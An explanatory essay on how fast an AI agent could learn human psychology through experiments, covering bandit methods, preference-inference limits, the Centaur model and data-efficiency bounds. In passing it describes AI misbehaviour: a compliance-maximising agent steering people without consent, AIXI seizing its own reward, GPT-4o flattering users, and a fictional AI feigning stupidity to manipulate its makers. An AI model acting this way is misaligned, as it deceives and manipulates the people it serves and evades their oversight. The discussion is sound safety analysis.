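# Can a capable agent learn human psychology through experimentation, and how long would it take?

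## What does it mean to learn human psychology by experiment?

Learning human psychology by experiment means acting on people, watching how they respond, and using the results to predict or influence what they do next. Psychologists have done this since the nineteenth century, and companies do it whenever they show two versions of a web page to different visitors. An artificial agent (a system that chooses actions to bring about some result) could do it too. An agent that predicts people well is better able to persuade, deceive or evade them, so it matters for AI safety how much an agent could learn this way, and how many people and how much time it would need. No study has tested this from start to finish. The evidence is partial and comes from learning theory, experimental psychology and AI systems with narrower tasks.

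### One point for every yes

Suppose an agent phones people and invites them to join a free service. Its *reward* for each call is one point for a "yes" and zero for a "no", and its *objective* is to get the largest possible total reward. No rule limits how it gets a yes. It can open the conversation by describing the service (opening A) or by asking for a small favour first (opening B). Its *prior knowledge*, what it knows about people before it starts, is almost nothing, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each opening. Under that assumption, the right estimate of an opening's success rate after s yeses and f refusals is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is one half before any calls.

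The agent tries opening A and hears "no", so its estimate for A drops to 1/3. It then tries B three times and hears "yes", "no" and "yes", which moves its estimate for B to 2/3, then 1/2, then 3/5. Each call is a *trial*, meaning one action towards a person and the response the agent observes. B now looks better, but an agent that always picks the higher estimate might never use A again, and it would have dropped A over a single refusal. Given these four calls, there is still a 20% chance that A is the better opening. Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, so it has a 20% chance of choosing A for the fifth call.

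*Reinforcement learning* covers methods that improve behaviour through this loop of acting, observing and updating. They make actions that brought reward more likely and other actions less likely. Prior knowledge changes how much each result shifts the agent's estimates. If the agent had started with records of a hundred earlier calls using A, thirty of them successful, the one refusal would have lowered its estimate of A's success rate by about a third of a percentage point.

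Economists have run a similar loop on real people. For *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) worked with a service that gives farming advice by phone in India. The trial's public registration, *Adaptive Treatment Assignment for Policy Choice* (2021), gives the aim as signing up as many rice farmers as possible. The calls were automated and always asked the same questions. The six treatments combined a morning or evening call with a text message an hour ahead, a day ahead or not at all, according to *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, a project page from PxD, the organisation behind the service. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered all five enrolment questions. PxD started a new wave of calls to about 600 numbers every other day from 3 June 2019, for 17 waves. Comparing the six ways of placing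 a call therefore took roughly five weeks and 10,000 phone numbers.

Thompson sampling soon stops testing options that look bad, which improves results during the trials but makes it harder to find the best option. Kasy and Sautmann wanted to make the best choice after the experiment, so in that experiment they gave each treatment a share proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability that it is the best. With probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the leader gets 47% of the next wave, instead of 80% under Thompson sampling. An agent that expects to use its knowledge for years has a similar reason to accept fewer yeses early on. Each farmer received only one treatment, though, so the results apply to farmers in general and don't show how one person changes after several calls.

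Rewarding approval can also teach a system behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. This is imperfect evidence because the update combined several changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Small user tests before the launch had looked fine, which is unsurprising if they measured roughly what the training rewarded, which was whether people liked the answers.

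### Watching people and intervening on them

An agent could also study records of what people have already done. But these records are prone to confounding, where two things go together because a third factor drives both. For example, people who see an advert for running shoes buy more running shoes than people who don't, partly because of the advert and partly because the platform chose to show it to likely buyers.

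Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, measured the size of this error using 663 Facebook advertising experiments in which chance decided who could see the advert. The median advert raised page views by 29%, additions to a shopping cart by 18% and purchases by 5%. They then set the control groups aside and tried to recover the same effects by comparing people who saw the advert with people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 features of each user. The better of two statistical methods gave 83%, 58% and 24% for the same three outcomes, and the other gave 173%, 176% and 64%. Even the better method, with far more data than most advertisers ever see, overstated the effect on purchases almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the methods, because the platform doesn't keep a record of everything that determined who saw which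 advert.

Intervening avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who is called in the evening and who in the morning, the two groups differ on average only in the time of the call, and the agent doesn't need to know what the confounding factors are. But the agent has to keep randomizing. If it uses opening B on people who sound friendly, B will seem to work well, and the agent's records will be confounded again. One remedy is to keep some randomness in every choice and record the probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers corrections that rely on such known probabilities, and notes that they do not extend to data from an unknown assignment process.

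### Four things the agent might learn

"Human psychology" is too broad for a single time estimate. The phone agent might learn what people will do, why they do it, what they value, or how to change what they do, and each takes a different amount of time.

A *response model* predicts what people will do in a given situation, with or without an explanation. A simple example is "people say yes more often to evening calls." *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a model needs only the properties that matter for its purpose. To compare six ways of placing a call, an agent only needs to count how often people say yes to each. Learning takes longer as the number of situations the model has to cover grows.

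A *mechanism model* describes the mental processes behind the behaviour. Evening calls may work because people have time to listen, or because they are tired and give in. Both explanations fit every call so far, but they predict different results for a call on a free Sunday morning, when people are rested and have time. The agent has to think of that trial and run it, then do the same for the next pair of explanations. This will usually take longer than counting, but the extra time is worthwhile when circumstances change, because a bare response model tends to lose accuracy in situations unlike those it was fitted to.

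People's values are harder to infer from their behaviour. Someone who agrees to a service on a call may want the service or may just want the call to end, and a thousand more calls of the same kind won't show which. The time needed therefore depends on whether the agent can find any trials in which people with these two motives would act differently. How far any behaviour can separate values from reasoning is a separate problem.

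*Steering* means choosing actions so that people behave as the objective requires, which may involve changing their values instead of discovering them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes systems that could gradually shift a user's preferences towards their own ends while appearing to serve them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, sets the standard that influence should serve the user's own goals, be transparent, and leave room for informed refusal. A compliance objective, such as maximizing the number of times people say yes, puts influence ahead of the user's interests before any interaction starts.

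Steering can be quick. An agent that settles on opening B after a few dozen calls is already steering people, with no theory of them at all. How much of a model it needs depends on how far ahead its goals reach, and there is a theorem about this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of its environment. An agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must contain one, and an outsider could extract it by offering the agent pairs of goals and noting which it goes for. If the agent handles sequences of n steps and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the probabilities extracted this way are off by at most

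√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability of the event. For something that happens half the time, and an agent that does 90% as well as possible, the bound is about 25 percentage points at ten steps and 7.5 at a hundred.

So an agent that could lead people through a long chain of commitments would need a good response model, even if nobody designed it to have one. The theorem requires the model to capture what follows what, but not why, and it doesn't say how many trials the learning takes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Both versions fit people imperfectly, because they assume that the agent can always get back from any state to any other, and a person who has seen through a trick doesn't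 go back to not knowing it.

### Why an agent would run the trials

Nothing so far explains why an agent would study people unless somebody told it to. The usual argument needs five premises.

1. The agent picks actions by how much it expects them to advance its objective.
2. What people do affects whether the objective comes about. They pay or refuse, help or get in the way, leave a system running or switch it off.
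3. The agent's actions affect what people do, and it is unsure how.
4. Knowing more would sometimes lead it to a better action.
5. At least one available trial costs less than that improvement is worth.

Together these give the agent a reason to run the trial, and none of them specifies what the objective is. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists information among the means that philosophers have proposed, along with resources and self-preservation. Tarsney's formal treatment assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which he grants is a substantive assumption. He also shows that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals, so instrumental convergence is less useful for prediction than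 it seems.

Another objection, from Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he has other values. He is arguing against the much stronger claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, so the modest claim that agents have a reason to learn how people respond seems to survive. But it doesn't follow that they would act on that reason at people's expense. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that current models apply other values to a badly specified task, but it is weak evidence about what they do under pressure from a reward,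 and GPT-4o also learned to flatter.

An agent with a limited task may have no reason to learn human psychology. If it only has to check a proof and then stop, premise 2 fails, because nothing anyone does affects the result. In most useful jobs, people do affect the result, since somebody has to supply the inputs, accept the output or pay for it.

### AIXI, the agent with nothing else in its objective

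The clearest example of an agent without constraints is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains informally how it works. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could produce, each with its own rule for giving rewards, and gives simpler worlds exponentially more weight. After each action, it shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted what it observed. To choose its next action, it calculates the total reward each plan would bring on average across all these worlds and follows the best plan.

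If programs can reproduce human behaviour, some of these worlds contain people, and AIXI would come to favour the worlds whose people respond as real people do. It would try an unfamiliar opening only when it expected the extra yeses later to outweigh the calls it might waste, and it would stop experimenting once it was sure enough. No computer can run AIXI, but its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) dramatises this ideal of learning from very little data.

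Even AIXI doesn't always experiment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent believes that any departure from a script will bring zero reward forever. If following the script brings tolerable reward, the agent never departs from it and never learns whether the belief is true. A prior can also lead to too much exploration. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated approximations of AIXI searching a small grid for a single source of reward. The version with less prior knowledge kept exploring after it had found the source, and collected less reward.

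*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) argues that AIXI would seize control of its own reward if it could. For the phone agent, that means making points register without anybody saying yes, so AIXI would study people only while they were the best way to get points. The paper also presents a variant without this incentive, which runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so the reward is settled before the agent can affect anything outside, and it gains nothing by shaping the outside world. A built-in constraint can therefore remove the reason to steer people outside the room, at least in theory. The design is as impossible to run as AIXI, and its safety proof rests on a formal assumption about what the agent comes to believe. The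 agent also still has a reason to learn how the operator responds.

Human researchers work under constraints that AIXI's calculation does not include. A psychologist who wanted to run the phone study would normally need approval from an ethics committee, which can take months and may be refused. She would have to ask people for their consent, which tells them that they are in a study and loses everyone who declines. If she deceived them, she would have to explain the deception afterwards (*debriefing*), and people who know the trick are of little use for testing it again. She would also have to keep the risk of harm low, which rules out trials that frighten people, isolate them or put them in debt. An agent without these constraints would save time and could run trials that nobody may lawfully run. Even the team in India left out phone numbers on the national do-not-disturb list. An agent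 that sought only to maximise the number of yeses would leave them out only if it expected too few yeses from them to justify the calls.

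## Can behaviour alone reveal how people reason?

Even an agent that could run any trial it liked would be limited in what it could learn about people's values from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a complete record of what someone would do in every situation fits many combinations of wants and ways of reasoning, including some with opposite wants. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't identify the right one either. An agent can still predict people's behaviour very well. Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices, is the best-known attempt to do this without a theory of how people think.

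### Cake or fruit

A café offers a customer a slice of cake or a bowl of fruit, both free, and she takes the cake. At least three accounts fit:

- *Sensible*: she wants cake more than fruit, and she plans well.
- *Perverse*: she wants fruit more than cake, but she always does whatever serves her wants worst.
- *Habit*: she has no wants in the matter and takes cake out of fixed habit.

Suppose the café starts charging for the cake. She buys it at £2, but at £3.50 she takes the free fruit. The sensible account explains this if cake is worth £4 to her and fruit £1. The cake leaves her £2 better off at the lower price and 50p better off at the higher one, while the fruit always leaves her £1 better off. The perverse account reverses every sign, so that cake is worth −£4 to her, fruit is worth −£1, and she likes losing money. The cake then scores −2 at the lower price and −0.5 at the higher one,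 against −1 for the fruit. She picks the lowest score each time, so she again buys the cake at £2 and takes the fruit at £3.50. The habit account can explain her choices with a more detailed habit, such as taking cake when it costs less than £3.

Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour. Suppose she says she prefers cake. On the sensible account, she is telling the truth. On the perverse account, she wants to tell the truth but does the opposite of what she wants, as usual. On the habit account, "cake" is just what she says when somebody asks.

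The perverse and habit accounts can be made to fit every further experiment in the same way. If you reverse all the scores and then pick the lowest, you always get the option that had the highest score before, so the perverse account always fits as well as the sensible one. A habit can be made to fit any response. It needn't be a long list of responses, because we can describe it with the same sum that the sensible account uses, without calling any part of that sum a want.

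The same problem often arises with accounts more plausible than the perverse one. If the customer takes fruit whenever she has a minute to think, she may have wanted fruit all along and given in to temptation on the other days. Or she may want cake, and choose fruit when she has time to worry about how it looks. Two friends who watched all the same lunches could disagree about which she wants.

### The steps of the theorem

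Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent already knows the person's *policy*, π, which is what they would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, represents how the person reasons, including their biases, and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, and the agent has to find the right pair.

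1. Any reward function fits some planner. A planner could ignore its input and always produce π, so whatever R is, there is a p for which p(R) = π.
2. Some odd pairs are easy to build from π alone. The habit pair joins a planner that ignores wants to a reward of zero for everything. The "never wrong" pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both halves of the never-wrong pair gives a person who always does what they want least.
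3. These odd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, since applying p to R does exactly that, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The odd pairs add only a few instructions to π, so they are close to the minimum.
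4. Every pair has an opposite that is about equally simple. If (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses a reward function before using it. Reversing signs takes a very short program.
5. The pair that people would call reasonable is probably more complex than the odd ones.

The first two steps follow from the definitions. Steps 3 and 4 depend on the programming language, because somebody could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. They state step 5 as a conjecture, and argue for it on the grounds that a reasonable account must include the exact size of every bias. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect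 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would also depend on who was judging, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. But even if step 5 were false, the agent still couldn't tell a person's wants from their exact opposites, because of step 4.

An agent acting on someone's behalf could therefore do great harm. If it assumes nothing about how people plan, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

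### What people assume about each other

People constantly judge one another's motives, and they often agree. The theorem applies to these judgements too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that people did not learn from observation. One of these is probably that people mostly try to get what they want, which is enough to rule out the perverse customer.

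An agent could start with assumptions of this kind. A common choice is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. The agent can then estimate a reward function from their choices. But many human mistakes are systematic. If the customer gives in to temptation every day, an agent that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she loves cake, and more trials will make it more confident instead of correcting the error. Some methods do better by estimating particular biases, such as short-sightedness, along with what people want, but somebody has to decide which biases to look for.

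Armstrong's argument also suggests that an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable. If aliens understood each other because they shared built-in assumptions about motives, and those assumptions were nothing like ours, a human could record everything they did and still be wrong about what they wanted. An artificial agent with almost no prior knowledge would have the same problem with people.

The theorem shows that observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations is not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing assumptions are numerous or hard to supply. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would do. A language model has also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about why people do things, so it may have learned many of the assumptions that people share, though it would also have learned their disagreements.

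### An agent that doesn't care what people want

This is not a problem for an agent that only wants to predict people. The theorem assumes an agent that already predicts perfectly, and the rival accounts all make the same predictions. A café owner who wants to sell cake needs to know that the customer stops buying at £3, but not whether she truly wants the cake.

The limit is therefore much more serious for an agent trying to help people than for one trying to get them to agree to something. It also makes it harder to condemn steering as manipulation. An appendix to the paper defines manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by the standard of their own reward function. Applying that definition requires the right pair of reward function and reasoning process. On the habit account, or the account in which people are never wrong, nobody chooses badly, so nothing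 an agent did would count as manipulation.

The theorem also allows us to learn something about mechanisms. It applies to accounts that make the same predictions in every possible situation, but most competing explanations in psychology differ in at least one, as the two explanations of the evening calls did for a free Sunday morning. But it can be difficult to find a trial that separates two theories. Separate runs of AUTO-PSYCH, an AI system that conducts its own psychology experiments, ended with different models that made similar predictions.

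### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single response model for a large part of experimental psychology. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 published experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as plain text, giving the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Many of the experiments are *bandit* tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Others cover memory, category learning and decisions under risk.

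They then created Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the participants' responses. The training left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the total. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, one added a third option to a bandit task that had two, and one moved to logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. The score for each model is the probability it gave to what people actually did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to ordinary probabilities, the results are:

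| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. The average improvement of seven percentage points is useful but not enormous. Both language models scored low on logical reasoning. The cognitive model's 38% on the three-option task is surprising, because it is barely better than giving each option a probability of one third. That model came from the two-option version of the task.

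### Does Centaur model the mind?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and many cognitive scientists objected. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. The paper argues that Centaur excludes almost no results, because the same training would fit nearly any data with regular patterns, human or not, whereas a theory of memory would exclude, for example, memories that become easier to recall as time passes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. In the paper's tests, it could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could be made to "respond" in a millisecond, according to a *Science* article quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025).

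In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur never takes part in any of the 160 experiments. It does the same task every time, which is to read the beginning of a story about a participant and continue it. That description seems right, but it also fairly describes what an agent needs to do to predict what somebody will do next.

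Centaur may also predict well for the wrong reasons, which would be more damaging. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text Centaur was given for four tasks. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it still predicted better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the answers, although it did best with the text intact. The result with the order to answer J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text showed a participant pressing other keys too, so a good predictor would have ignored the order.

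Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of this test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, so the finding that instructions matter little held up. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only the past choices. Past choices alone therefore don't explain the accuracy, at least for models trained in the same way as Centaur.

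Another test is to let the model make all the choices itself, without a real participant's choices to follow. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tried this on a task with two options, where one pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 trials. People notice and switch within several trials. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the old option to the end. Llama without the extra training predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly. (The comparison data for this task came from a standard model of learning, not from real participants.)

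The two teams also disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, when making its own choices, scored about as many points as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues didn't find that it adjusted its exploration to the number of choices left. The teams used different measures, so both findings could be correct, but a model that matches people's overall score and exploration without making this adjustment is a poor substitute for a participant.

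Even a perfect match with people's behaviour would not show how they reason. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it, and these models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Models trained differently can make much the same predictions, which is the practical counterpart of the theorem.

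The Centaur team doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's paper before publication. The nearest thing to an answer is *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, in which two team members, Binz and Schulz (2026), now describe Centaur as a black box and introduce its replacement, CORE, which they built from established ideas in psychology. CORE reads the same kind of transcript and stores associations in layers of memory. It writes only its prediction errors to memory, meaning the difference between what came next and what it predicted from memory, and older associations fade at a rate that depends on the context. It has about 450,000 parameters, against Centaur's 70 billion.

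On new sessions from 62 studies, CORE gave people's actual choices an average probability of 64%, compared with 52% for Centaur. CORE had an advantage, because Binz and Schulz fitted it to other sessions of the same studies, while Centaur had only the older Psych-101 data. More impressively, when CORE generated choices itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original experiments. It did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it contains no knowledge beyond what happens in psychology experiments. Binz and Schulz concede that CORE is not a full account of the mechanism either. Its principles have a psychological meaning, but nobody can yet explain how it computes what to store and what to forget.

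### When the mechanism matters

An agent that keeps meeting the same kinds of people in the same kinds of situation does not need to know the mechanism behind their behaviour. But a model often loses accuracy under *distribution shift*, when somebody uses it in situations that differ from those that supplied its data.

Suppose the café starts charging £1 for the fruit and offers the cake at £3.50. A response model with the rule "she takes cake when it costs less than £3" predicts that she'll take the fruit. But if she decides by subtracting the price from what each item is worth to her, she'll buy the cake, because it leaves her 50p better off and the fruit leaves her with nothing. Someone who had learned how she decides could predict this without a new trial. The perverse account also predicts it, because it uses the same calculation with the signs reversed. So an agent's model can predict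 her choices correctly in new situations and still have her wants exactly backwards.

Oh and Gobet's models were much less accurate on unfamiliar experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models they compared most closely performed almost equally, giving people's choices an average probability of 58% to 60%. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the range was 36% to 45%, and the larger models did clearly better. The best language model without any training on human choices scored 42% on these experiments, ahead of 11 of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet had trained. Choices are harder to predict in some experiments than in others, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole fall from about 59% to about 40%. The wider gap between models on the new experiments is better evidence that unfamiliarity matters, and a test on familiar experiments alone would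 not have revealed it.

The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that models with explicit mechanisms transfer better, only the more obvious claim that models with correct mechanisms should. In the bandit task with the added third option, the explicit cognitive model transferred far worse than Centaur, which has no stated mechanism. Namazova and colleagues found the opposite on a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, where people have to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. A model designed for that test beat Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them. Binz and Schulz's test of CORE doesn't settle whether explicit mechanisms improve transfer, because it used new sessions of studies that CORE had already been fitted to.

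An agent that begins with a good response model can use it to look for the mechanism behind people's responses. Binz and colleagues did this using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. A language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted much worse than the response model, Centaur. Among the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, they found that people had sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A simple weighted mixture of counting and reliability then matched Centaur's fit. This analysis needed no new participants, and the original experiment had fewer than 100. The mixture could still be wrong about how people decide, but it makes definite predictions about sets of ratings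 that people haven't yet been shown, so an agent would know which trial to run next.

Steering makes distribution shift more likely, because the agent changes people's circumstances from those in which it learned to predict them. In the task where the payoffs swap, predicting that the customer will repeat her last choice works on nearly every trial. It fails when she notices the swap and changes her mind, which is when an agent planning to change the payoffs most needs an accurate prediction.

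## How few observations could be enough in principle?

In principle, an agent could pick the right theory of how people respond out of a million candidates with about 170 yes-or-no trials, even if noise flipped 30% of the answers. At one trial every six seconds, that would take about 17 minutes. But this assumes that the right theory is among the million and that the agent can always find a trial on which the remaining theories disagree. Even an extremely intelligent agent could fail to meet either condition.

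### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument for learning from very little data is a piece of fiction. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars start to brighten and dim, one every second. The flickers form a binary message. After about seven weeks, people have four million bits, which form a picture, and a second picture starts to arrive ten years later. From a handful of these pictures, they work out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from, which has five dimensions of space.

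Yudkowsky then breaks off and claims that a superintelligence with a webcam, reasoning ideally from what it saw, would have thought of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be considering Einstein's.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data. On average, one more bit can't remove more than half of the probability spread over the remaining theories. A lucky answer may remove 99% of it, but that answer comes only 1% of the time, and the other answer removes just 1%. He argues that human science falls so far short of this limit that the limit is little guide to what a better reasoner could do.

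At the end of the story, the senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People study them, pretend to be stupid, and talk them into giving Earth access to their version of the Internet. All this takes thirty minutes for the senders. The people of Earth stand for an AI and the senders for us.

This story is fiction, so it can make an idea vivid but isn't evidence that anything like it could happen. Its own figures also weaken its lesson about scarce data. Half a billion years pass on Earth during three of the senders' days, so the senders' thirty minutes are about 3.5 million years for the people studying them. If a picture kept arriving every ten years, people would have seen about 350,000 pictures in that time, or more than a trillion bits. They also started with a mature science of evolution, which they used to guess what sort of creature the senders were. So the ending is mostly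 about the advantage of thinking fast. An AI might also think faster than people, but it would still have to wait for them to answer.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took the claim about the apple literally and argued that no intelligence could do it. Frames of the same fall are highly correlated, so the twenty-first adds almost nothing to what the first few show. The video also lacks the evidence needed to distinguish one theory of gravity from another. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam would show them falling side by side, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

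Simpler theories would also fit the video. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without any law of gravity.

Some readers replied that titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, since considering a theory is not the same as believing it. Others argued that general relativity might look simple to a reasoner who knew all the relevant mathematics, because simplicity depends on how briefly a law can be stated, not on how much computing it takes to apply. A real photograph also contains more than its subject, such as colour fringes from the lens and reflections in drops of water, and somebody must have built the camera and chosen to show the picture. But the reasoner would have to work out how the laws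 of physics produce the numbers a camera records, and that connection could take much longer to describe than the laws themselves. One defender of Yudkowsky's general point declined to defend the three frames, because the point doesn't depend on them. That seems right. A good reasoner can learn far more from the same data than people usually do, but it is still limited by the information the data contain.

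For psychology, the relevance of the observations matters more than their number. A video of a falling rock would look much the same whichever species had filmed it. When readers of the story raised this point, one replied that the video would still reveal the planet's gravity and something about the film-makers' eyes. Another answered that such facts are consistent with a wide range of psychologies and would hardly narrow down how to manipulate anybody. The phone agent is much better placed than a webcam because it can change one thing about a call and keep the rest the same. Cavendish needed his apparatus to get that kind of control.

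### A million theories and a lot of noise

Suppose the phone agent has a million theories of how people respond to calls. It considers them equally likely, and exactly one is right. If it can design each call so that half of the remaining theories predict "yes" and half predict "no", every answer removes half of them. Twenty calls are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If it instead tested one theory at a time, it would need about half a million calls on average.

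People are less consistent than this. They mishear the question, or they are busy, or they say yes and don't know why. Suppose that chance reverses 30% of the answers. The information in an answer is then the agent's uncertainty about it beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the right theory. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the same subtraction to measure the information in human behaviour. If chance reverses a proportion q of the answers, each well-chosen trial yields at most

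1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

For q = 0.3, this is 0.12 bits. The agent needs about 20 bits, so it needs about 170 trials. The same sum for other amounts of noise gives:

| Answers reversed by chance | Bits per answer | Trials for a million theories | Trials for a billion theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 | 56 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 170 | 250 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 2,800 | 4,100 |

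Testing a thousand times as many theories takes only about 80 more trials when the noise is 30%. Noise has a much larger effect on the number of trials needed. The bottom row describes theories that differ only in whether 45% or 55% of people will say yes. This is not an extreme case. Psychologists would call it a small effect, and small effects are why many real experiments need large samples.

These figures are minimums, and an agent that wants to be very sure of its answer needs somewhat more. They also assume that a trial which splits the theories in half always exists. The first few splits may be easy, but the remaining theories will make the same predictions in most situations, and the agent may have to search hard for one where their predictions differ. The sensible and perverse accounts of the café customer make the same predictions in every situation, so no number of trials would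 be enough to tell them apart.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If someone misunderstands the question, she will make the same mistake each time the agent asks it. The agent can ask different people instead, but then it has to allow for differences between them. And if the right theory isn't on the list, the agent will end up with a wrong one. It may be very confident in that theory, because the calculation compares each theory only with the others on the list.

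### Solomonoff's bound

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way, in principle, to avoid leaving out the right theory. His prediction method, which AIXI uses, gives every program that could have produced the data a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits.

Suppose first that a program of K bits generates the data with no randomness, and that the predictor always predicts the next bit backed by more total weight. Each time the predictor is wrong, it discards the programs that were wrong, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The right program is never discarded. After K mistakes, the remaining weight is at most what the right program started with, so no other program has any weight left. The predictor therefore makes at most about K mistakes, however long the data go on.

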